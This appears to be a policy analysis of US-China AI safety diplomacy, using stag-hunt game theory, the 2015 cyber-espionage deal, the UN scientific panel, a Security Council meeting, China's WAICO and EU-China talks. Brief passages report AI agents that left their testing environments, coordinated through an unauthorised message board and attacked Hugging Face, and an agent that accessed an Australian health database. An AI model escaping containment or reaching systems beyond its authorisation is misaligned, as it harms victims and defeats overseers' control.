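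Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes a paradox in which each side seeks security through a technological lead, but both may end up less secure. She wants talks on a limited set of high-risk issues, including cyber attacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. But she says the exchange has to be reciprocal, and that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments defined by the United States alone. China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun similarly called in September for a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Anadolu Agency.

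Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua's CISS, would start from the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. He wants to bring in other nuclear powers and work out more detailed controls. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to rule out.

Xiao calls a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development as a threat, and Beijing for not publishing its own agenda, which leaves the Americans to set one. She also asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. That would be a real concession for Washington, so talks on her terms would require more of the US than American advocates usually assume.

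### When caution pays

A simple game shows why each government's beliefs about the other matter so much. Suppose each must choose between caution, meaning holding back a new model until it passes safety tests, and racing to release it. The table shows one government's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| This government's choice | The other is cautious | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 | 0 |
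| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Two rival governments each do best if both are cautious. A government that is cautious alone does worst, because it falls behind and is still exposed to its rival's accidents.

Let *p* be the probability, in this government's view, that the other will be cautious. On average, caution then yields 4*p* and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is above two thirds.

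A government that sees a 60% chance that its rival will be cautious expects a payoff of 2.4 from caution and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 75%, it expects 3 from caution and 2.75 from racing, so it chooses caution. If talks can raise the estimate from 60% to 75%, they can change what a purely selfish government does, even without a treaty or goodwill.

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyzes a version in which neither government knows how keen the other is to arm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the other government would arm whatever happened. A government nervous enough to arm at a 2% risk then arms too. That raises the risk, so a slightly calmer government also arms, and so on. Under some conditions, an arms race becomes certain, even though almost every possible government would have preferred that nobody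 armed. But the paper also shows that if governments that would arm whatever happened are rare enough, exchanging messages beforehand can bring the chance of a race close to zero.

All of this depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Those who put competition first think this is closer to the truth.

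### Aumann's objection

Even with these payoffs, it's not obvious that talking would help. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained why in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). A government that plans to race gets 3 if its rival is cautious and only 2 if its rival races too, so it will promise caution to encourage the rival to be cautious. A government that plans to be cautious will make the same promise, so hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of what the government will do.

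Baliga and Sjöström cite the example of 1935, when Germany agreed to limit its navy to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British thought the risk worth taking even though they found German strength hard to assess, but Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to keep.

Experiments only partly support Aumann's argument. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students play several such games for small sums of money. In one game, cooperating was the better choice only if a player thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, the same threshold as in the AI example. Both players cooperated in 21% of pairings without messages, and in 84% when one player could first send a note saying what he or she intended to do. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found a weaker effect when both players sent messages. In 81% of cases, players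 announced that they would cooperate, but they cooperated in only 42% of cases, compared with 19% without messages.

The order of events also mattered. In a riskier version of Charness's game, both players cooperated in 88% of pairings when the sender wrote the note before choosing, but in only 38% when everyone knew that the sender had already chosen. Two governments whose companies are already building the next models seem closer to the second case. In another of Charness's games, betrayal always paid more, and players kept their promises to cooperate only about one time in ten. The players in these experiments were students playing for small sums, so their choices are a poor guide to how presidents would behave.

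### Evidence that is harder to fake

Advocates of talks can accept Aumann's point about promises, because a dialogue also produces other kinds of evidence. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives the example of a job applicant. If weak applicants would claim high ability as readily as strong ones, the claim is worthless, and the employer can learn only from something that requires effort or money from the applicant.

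Sheehan thinks technical discussion can work this way. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans cannot just believe them. But over a series of meetings, they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and built safeguards against it. For example, a team that has never tried to contain a misbehaving model would struggle to spend two days describing failed attempts to do so.

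To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Washington starts with a 60% estimate that China will be cautious, and that the probability of China having done serious testing work is 90% if it is cautious and 45% if it is racing. If the talks show that the work exists, the estimate rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18), or 75%, and caution becomes the better choice. A promise that both kinds of government would make leaves the estimate at 60%. If the talks show that the work does not exist, the estimate drops to about 21%, and Washington has a stronger reason to race.

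Repeated talks can help too. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side knows strictly more than the other. This theoretical result does not guarantee that any particular series of meetings will do so. Sheehan seeks confidence that the other side understands the risks, not confidence in its intentions, and he accepts that a government that understands a risk may still fail to act on it.

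Aumann's problem is more severe for the incident channel. A government whose model had escaped into Chinese networks would say it was an accident, but so would a government that had sent the model on purpose. The message becomes believable when the sender includes information an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the addresses the model is using or how to shut it down.

This somewhat weakens the case for talks, because disclosures that are easy to make reveal little about a government's intentions. Chan's selective sharing would begin with public information, which a racing government could discuss as comfortably as a cautious one. It could build working habits but would barely change either side's estimate of whether the other is racing. Changing that estimate would take a more awkward disclosure, such as the record of a test that a country's own model had failed. Neither government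 has yet offered such a record in public.

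## The case for putting competition first

Some people doubt that better information about China should change what the United States does. They think the country that leads in AI will be safer than the one that follows, so talks deserve little weight and do harm if they slow the leader down. Beijing is distrustful too, and sees American concern about safety as a way to keep China behind.

### The argument from a lead

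Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, is also one of the most prominent advocates of staying ahead of China on AI. In June, he ranked the risk of China getting ahead above concerns about safety or jobs (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, he told a Breitbart event that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

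Chris McGuire gives the fuller argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit. He estimated the American lead at eight months and thought tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He argues that a narrower gap would let China threaten the United States with AI-enabled cyber attacks and military operations. He also argues that a wider gap would give Beijing a reason to negotiate, because it would fear American capabilities and expect Washington to catch any cheating.

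A lead could also give a country time to be cautious. A country 18 months ahead can test a model for six months and still release it a year ahead. But this only works if the country uses the time that way. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he was "not going to stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

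A lead also does not protect a country from its own accidents; the models that broke into Hugging Face were American. Criminals could also get dangerous capabilities, because one that only American firms have today may be in a freely downloadable Chinese model eight months later. McGuire accepts part of this. He says that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation.

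Trump's objection is broader. In the same UN speech, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who warned about global warming, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). He had already called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the department to watch AI closely. The department can prosecute an American company after something goes wrong, but it has no power over Chinese laboratories and no obvious way to tell Beijing that an American model has escaped.

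The same administration proposed a way to do that. Bessent offered China the incident channel 12 days after saying that nothing else would matter, and the White House announced it three days after Trump's UN speech. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. But the two positions are compatible, because an incident channel doesn't slow anyone down, and a government determined to win still has reason to stop its rival from mistaking an accident for an attack.

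### Delay and bad faith

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, take the hardest line. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China wants controls on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. As a result, they argue, the United States would slow down and China would catch up.

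They also think that verification would fail. A single model can draft a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in any inventory. (By the article's own note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the authors edited it.)

Most of this case applies to a treaty that limits capabilities, which neither government has proposed. One of its supporters' examples also complicates the argument from a lead. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets and had broken into roughly four. The tool did 80 to 90% of the work. China did not need to catch up with Anthropic because it could use Anthropic's own product.

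McGuire's charge of bad faith does apply to talks. China complained about chip controls in Geneva in 2024, and he concludes from this that Beijing sees dialogue as a way to get technology. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have partly blamed the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions. Talks can also cause delay without producing an agreement. If Washington held back a new restriction to avoid spoiling a meeting, as Xiao has asked both sides to do, China would gain time merely by scheduling a meeting.

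McGuire still supports a dialogue, as long as it deals only with safety and Washington tightens export controls at the same time. Semafor found that opinion in Washington did not divide neatly by party. Some people distrusted China but saw value in a channel, and others thought a dialogue could backfire.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The 2015 understanding between Obama and Xi on the cyber theft of trade secrets is probably the closest precedent for a narrow US-China promise about computers, and people still disagree about whether China kept it. It did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. When Obama announced it, he said the United States did not steal secrets for commercial gain, so by his account only China had anything to give up.

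Along with the promise, the two governments agreed that officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. They also agreed to set up a hotline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015 United States China Cyber Agreement* suggests that an American threat of sanctions helped bring China to the agreement.

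The best-known evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China. The figures below are from the Council on Foreign Relations' *US China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* and The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*.

| Date | Break-ins FireEye counted |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 |
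| Early 2015 | Just over 30 |
| Around the September 2015 agreement | About two dozen |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 10 |

Roughly 70% of the fall came before the promise, so something else must explain most of it. In May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Some Obama officials credited a mix of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces at the time, which may have disrupted the hackers or brought them under tighter control.

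The fall continued after September 2015, and by the following June Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word. But FireEye's report, *Red Line Drawn*, found that 13 suspected Chinese groups had broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016. In Fortune's *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), a FireEye analyst described intruders packaging data, as they usually do just before stealing it, although the company had not seen them take any. A critic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to show any trend. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

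Scott Warren Harold of RAND, a research organisation, told The Cipher Brief's *Trust but Verify* that many observers suspected a "probably temporary" change of tactics. Later events gave that suspicion some support. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with acting in association with China's Ministry of State Security to hack technology service providers and, through them, their clients. US officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise. China denied the accusations. By then the twice-yearly meetings had lapsed and the two countries were in a trade war.

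On this record, China seems to have mostly kept a narrow promise for a year or two, with sanctions in the background, and then stopped keeping it as relations worsened. That is a reason not to rely on a Chinese promise for long, but it is hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's view that China signs agreements only to cheat. The case fits McGuire's mixture of pressure and dialogue rather well.

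However, it may be too favourable a precedent for AI. An article in Lawfare stresses that private companies supplied the evidence of compliance, which they could do because hackers leave traces on their victims' computers. A Chinese laboratory that skipped its safety tests would leave no traces in America. Promises about AI-enabled attacks, or about warning the other side of an escaped model, would be easier to check in this way than promises about how carefully each country develops its models.

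### Safety as containment

China's government set out its objection in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, published the day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. The initiative claims that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. Three years later, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned at the UN Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

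Chinese scholars and commentators connect AI diplomacy to the same grievance. In an essay published by NCAFP (2026) before the May summit, Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies listed easier access to high technology among Beijing's aims. *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), answered Bessent's September remarks by arguing that American restrictions had only spurred Chinese breakthroughs. It pointed to open Chinese models that match mainstream American ones at a fraction of the cost.

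McGuire wants Washington to widen its lead first and negotiate afterwards, when, he says, China "would have little leverage". A Chinese official who read this could reasonably suspect that a safety agreement was meant to make American superiority permanent.

Chinese sceptics therefore fear that safety rules would fix the American lead in place, while Dodge and Hochberg fear that they would erase it. Which of them is right depends on the rule. Suppose that China is eight months behind:

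- If both countries agree never to build a model more capable than today's best American one, China catches up in eight months and the lead disappears.
- If both halve their pace, the distance between them stays the same, but China now needs 16 months to cover it.
- If Washington restricts chips and otherwise carries on as before, only China slows down and the gap grows.

An agreement to exchange warnings does none of these things, which may be why China could accept the incident channel so quickly. Beijing does not oppose safety rules as such. It already requires companies to register their public AI services, and War on the Rocks describes Chinese rules that require models to reflect "core socialist values". But it objects to rules that the United States would write for both countries, or would use to justify controls on China alone.

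### Lewis on arms control

James Andrew Lewis takes a narrower position than these sceptics. He objects to arms control for now, citing the two countries' differing views of risk and a lack of data, but he does not object to talks.

The United States and China disagree about what counts as an AI risk, as well as which risks matter most. War on the Rocks notes that one Chinese text lists threats to "ideological safety" among the dangers of AI, alongside threats to public safety. An American delegation could not agree to reduce that risk without agreeing to censorship. Even a joint list of dangerous models would be hard to agree on if China wanted to include models that criticise the Communist Party.

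In nuclear arms talks, American and Soviet negotiators could count missile launchers, partly by photographing them from satellites, but AI has no agreed unit to count. Negotiators would learn little about what a laboratory does with its chips by counting them, and the same model can score differently on a test when someone gives it better tools.

The standards, principles and guidelines that Lewis prefers avoid some of this. Two governments can recommend the same test for whether a model helps with bioweapons, and each can apply it at home without knowing how many models the other has. But standards also affect competition. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong, 2026) argues that a country can strengthen its technological lead by setting standards. For example, a test designed for closed models that a company runs on its own servers could be hard for the developer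 of an open model to pass, and most Chinese models are open.

History also suggests that a lack of data is a reason to start talking early. The Soviet Union gave the United States official figures on its strategic weapons only with the SALT II treaty of 1979, after about a decade of negotiations. If Washington and Beijing wait for good data on each other's AI before discussing limits, they may never get it.

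### When racing always pays

In the game used to make the case for narrow talks, people who put competition first would raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5, because the winner might gain a lasting economic and military advantage.

| This government's choice | The other is cautious | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 5 | 2 |

Racing is now better by one point if the other government is cautious and by two points if it races, so even a government certain of its rival's caution would race. If *p* is again the probability that the other will be cautious, caution yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. At 60%, caution yields 2.4 and racing yields 3.8. At 75%, which was high enough to favor caution in the original game, caution yields 3 and racing yields 4.25.

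This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race and get 2 each, although mutual caution would have given them 4 each. Talk alone doesn't change the outcome, because it affects only *p*, and no value of *p* makes caution the better choice. Both would race even if only one government had these payoffs. If China had the original payoffs but knew that the United States had these, it would expect the United States to race and would race too.

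Talks can still matter when racing alone is worth less than 4, the value of mutual caution, but the governments need more trust as that payoff grows. If racing alone is worth 3.5, a government must be more than 80% sure that its rival will be cautious before it chooses caution itself. Above 4, something has to make racing alone less attractive. With a payoff of 5, the average penalty would have to exceed one point, so if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed two. Talks could help to design the inspections, but it would be the inspections and the penalty that changed each government's choice.

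Bessent's and Trump's remarks bear on different numbers in the table. When Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, he is describing how bad it would be to be cautious alone, which the table scores as 0. If that outcome is really worth −10, and racing alone is still worth 3, caution is the better choice only if *p* is above 12/13, or about 92%. Convincing evidence could in principle meet this very demanding standard. Trump's talk of something bigger than the industrial revolution is about how much there is to gain. If he is right, and one country could keep most of the gains for itself, racing alone may well be worth more than 4.

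### Evidence on the payoffs

The payoff for racing alone depends largely on whether a lead lasts. If AI models speed up research enough at the leading laboratories that build them, the leader could pull further away each year, and the payoff would be closer to 5. If rivals keep catching up within months, it would be closer to 3. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that China's best models had closed most of the gap on benchmark scores during 2026 supports the lower figure, but scores also converge when a test becomes too easy. A better measure would be how many months Chinese developers take to match a given American result, tracked over several years.

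According to China Daily, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in October that Chinese developers can influence the world market without matching American ones everywhere, and that competition tends to pass the benefits of AI from developers to users. If he is right, winning the race would be worth less to the winner than Bessent and Trump suggest. But he was talking about commerce, and a military lead might work differently.

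Accidents are a reason not to race if they mainly hurt the country that races. Records of serious incidents could show whether hurried releases cause more of them and which countries they harm. When one American company's models attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, some of the harm fell on the United States itself.

Governments' decisions are also evidence. Roytburg reports that the Trump administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which a government that always prefers to race would be unlikely to do. But the administration was also in a wider dispute with Anthropic, so its reasons may have had little to do with safety. Clearer evidence that a government will sometimes put safety ahead of racing would be if it held back a leading model for failing a safety test, despite being on good terms with the company that made it. In China's case, the test would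 have to concern something like bioweapons or loss of control, since Beijing might block a model for its politics whatever it thought about the race.

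## The case for wider talks: the United Nations, China's new organization and Europe

The games used so far have only two players, but AI incidents also affect other countries. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two days later, the White House announced its incident channel with China. Neither the American nor the Chinese text would oblige the United States to warn Australia, a close ally, about a similar case.

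People who want wider talks argue that countries outside the United States and China bear much of the risk and may not feel bound by rules that two governments wrote for everyone. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued at a meeting at UN headquarters that the countries where people use AI should help set safety requirements, along with the countries that develop it.

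Other countries' consent also matters in practice. If Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody should publish a model that could help design a pathogen, a developer in France or the United Arab Emirates could still publish one, and criminals anywhere could download it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that major powers may have to make concessions to win other countries' consent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, but the treaty couldn't work unless other countries gave up the option of building nuclear weapons. By the time it opened for signature in 1968, those countries had bargained for stronger guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. India and Pakistan never joined, and both later tested nuclear weapons.

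Critics of large forums reply that AI is concentrated in two countries. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A deal between the two would cover about 90% of that computing power. Bringing in the other 191 UN members could take years and would add at most another 10%. Critics also expect large forums to drift from safety to development, because most governments worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

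### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states promised a scientific panel on AI and regular discussion of the technology. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, when the United States rejected "centralized control" of AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

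The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, chosen in a search across 140 countries. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including security, the economy and human rights. It finds that the length or difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late.

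The co-chairs did not recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. That makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves the hard policy choices to the Dialogue.

The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. The EU's statement, published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part as well. The agenda had four themes:

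- the opportunities and implications of AI
- the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons, proposed a pledge on child safety and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The EU warned against a race to the bottom and wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The session did not commit governments to anything on frontier models.

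The best evidence of drift comes from the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received over six months during the preparations. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups put safety first. A forum in which governments set the priorities will therefore tend to spend its time on capacity-building.

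However, the ranking doesn't show that governments think safety is unimportant, and safety requires some kinds of capacity. A government with nobody who can read an intrusion log can't report an AI incident, even if it has a channel for doing so. Governments may also consent only in return for help with capacity, as with nuclear technology in 1968. Training people to investigate incidents would do much more for safety than money for data centres, so the label "capacity-building" isn't enough to tell whether a programme has drifted away from safety.

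The complaint about speed is harder to answer. Nearly two years passed between the Compact and the Dialogue's first session, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. If growth continues at the rate the panel reports, AI agents' capacity for software tasks will increase roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the sessions. The General Assembly has authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more, though the panel has a three-year remit.

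The panel can move faster than the Dialogue. In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the panel published an account of how the agents had left their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Governments with no access to American intelligence could read this account. The US-China channel had not yet been announced when the attack took place. A public report that comes two months after an attack is too late to help a government stop it, but can help it prepare for the next one.

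Washington's attitude would hinder wider talks even if they were better organised. The administration complains in its AI Action Plan that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and that China increasingly influences them, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The United States would rather set standards by getting other countries to adopt American technology. But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was sceptical about supranational bodies but open to closer cooperation on some security threats. Washington might therefore accept a shared warning system, provided the UN doesn't run it.

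Tanner and colleagues also summarise a July discussion among policy specialists. Several saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would produce anything substantive in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as incidents involving open models. If they are right, wider talks depend on narrower US-China talks and can't replace them.

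### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council has far more power than the Dialogue, because it can impose legal duties on every member state. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the dangers of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

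France, which held the Council's presidency, had to explain why a body responsible for peace and security should discuss commercial software. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. AI was by then a common topic at the UN, mentioned in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate that month, up from five statements four years earlier.

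Bengio and three company heads briefed the UN Security Council. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for Bengio's licensing proposal, on Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

| Speaker | Proposals on incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition and a shared way to report them | Licences for frontier AI, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
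| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast, accurate reporting and classification, with secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Narrow agreements that every country can support, verification, and common safety tests |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did | Wider use of open-source AI |

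All four wanted better reporting of incidents, but not necessarily for the same readers. Altman wanted governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about threats through secure channels. Delangue wanted much more openness so that people around the world could learn from an attack. Publishing a full trace of an attack could help a hospital recognise a similar one, but it could also teach other attackers how it worked. A reporting system would probably need to send warnings privately at first and publish traces after the victims had fixed the weakness.

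Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Nearly every country could sign it, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans developing such weapons by any means. But the Convention has no inspection system, and another promise without one would add little. Amodei's proposal for ways to assess models and verify commitments would add more but be much harder to negotiate.

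BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. If companies can slow down voluntarily, racing can't always be their best choice. But other companies can't rely on OpenAI to slow down again, which is one reason to want common standards.

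Bengio's call for licences may have complicated his role on the panel. Two months earlier, he and Ressa had kept recommendations out of the panel's report to avoid politicising it. A scientist can reasonably hold political opinions, but a government that dislikes licensing could now cite his speech to dismiss the panel's findings.

Pakistan's warning about "denial of technology" was one of two main objections to the companies' approach. Roytburg reads it as a criticism of American chip controls, or of safety rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan's foreign minister also said that keeping human judgment and control over AI was the top priority. Pakistan therefore accepted safety as a goal, but it feared that richer countries would use safety to decide who gets the technology.

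Delangue objected that power was becoming too concentrated. According to Xinhua, he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders or between a handful of companies and countries and everyone else. Hugging Face hosts open models and would benefit from rules that favour them, but his argument is more than marketing, because closed American models had refused to help the company during a real attack. However, nobody can recall an open model after its release. A licensing system would therefore have to give defenders access to capable models without giving it to everyone.

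Michael Kratsios of the White House repeated his government's opposition to global governance, while China called for it, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States and China can each veto any substantive Security Council resolution, so a binding Council rule on frontier AI would need the consent of both, as a bilateral deal would, along with that of Russia, Britain and France.

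The meeting still let Pakistan object in public and let the victim of an AI attack describe it to governments that could face the next one. The bilateral talks could not have done either. Within three days, Washington and Beijing announced a version of the incident reporting that all four speakers wanted. They had discussed the idea in New York before the Council met, so it didn't come from the meeting.

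### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the APEC summit later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will tentatively be in Shanghai.

Pakistan is a founding member, but no major Western democracy has joined. Tanner and colleagues quote anonymous specialists who said that there were few high-level signatories, mostly from large emerging economies, and little African participation. This is awkward for China, which presents the organisation as a way to help poorer countries catch up.

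Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. They say it will help countries build their own AI capabilities and narrow the "intelligence gap", and they contrast it with an exclusive club. This appeals to governments that fear depending on a few American companies. These governments can also use China's open models immediately. The specialists thought China had so far done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing these models than through diplomatic commitments.

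China's plans include safety but do not put it first. At the Shanghai conference in July where China promoted WAICO, the Chinese state planning commission released an action plan for AI cooperation that listed security governance as one of eight areas. The conference's own statement, printed as Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), calls for a balance between development and security, but its first five points concern innovation and talent, the use of AI across the economy, open source, data, and sustainable AI. The statement does not bind WAICO, but it is a good guide to what the host wanted to emphasise.

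The specialists thought WAICO offered more show than clear commitments. Some also feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together deepen the division of AI governance into two camps. Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June. At its summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. The United States is evidently willing to take part in large meetings when they are about adopting AI and it chooses who attends.

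China answers the charge of rivalry by saying that WAICO is open to all and that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI. Some evidence supports this. Guterres attended the Shanghai conference, and a Chinese government research academy used a UN agency's summit in Geneva that month to launch a project for pooling ways to test models. But openness doesn't prevent duplication. In the week of the Global Dialogue, Geneva also hosted the UN's AI for Good summit and its annual forum on the information society. A foreign ministry with two or three people working on technology can't follow all of this, and WAICO adds another set of meetings.

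WAICO could also outlast the Dialogue, which is authorised for only one more session. If member states don't renew the Dialogue, a permanent organisation in Shanghai would be well placed to take over its role, whether or not China intended that.

WAICO would contribute to safety if it gave members a way to check the models they adopt, including Chinese ones. For example, it could publish tests for dangerous capabilities or require Chinese developers to report serious flaws to members. Training courses and free models would be valuable for development, but they wouldn't show member governments whether a model was safe.

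### What Europeans have discussed with China

The EU has had its own official channel to China on digital policy since September 2020, when the two held their first High-level Digital Dialogue. The second did not take place until September 2023, when Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice premier, led talks in Beijing on AI, online platforms and the movement of industrial data.

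The results on AI were slight. According to the European Commission's *Commission and China hold second High-level Digital Dialogue*, the Commission's delegation presented the planned AI Act, and the two sides exchanged views. They agreed to resume technical talks on information technology, which had also lapsed in 2020. The only document they signed was an action plan on the safety of products sold online, under which they would quickly exchange information about unsafe goods. The plan is a modest version of an incident channel, and it shows that the two sides could agree to share warnings when the subject was narrow and familiar.

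AI was harder partly because the EU's agenda was broader. According to ANSA (2023), Jourová said that the "extreme risks" of fast-growing AI called for global governance, but she also raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang. For many Europeans, an AI system used for repression is unsafe by definition. China's government was unlikely to discuss Xinjiang as a technical problem. The Commission could have made the conversation easier by leaving out human rights, but they are part of what its own law is meant to protect.

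More recent contacts have not filled the gap. In June 2026, the EU and China agreed on a new consultation mechanism with four working groups, but it covers trade and investment. Ng (2026), in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, reports deep disagreements over export controls and trade imbalances. The American talks on AI grew out of a trade channel, so the new mechanism could eventually cover AI too, but it would have the same problem of sharing an agenda with trade disputes.

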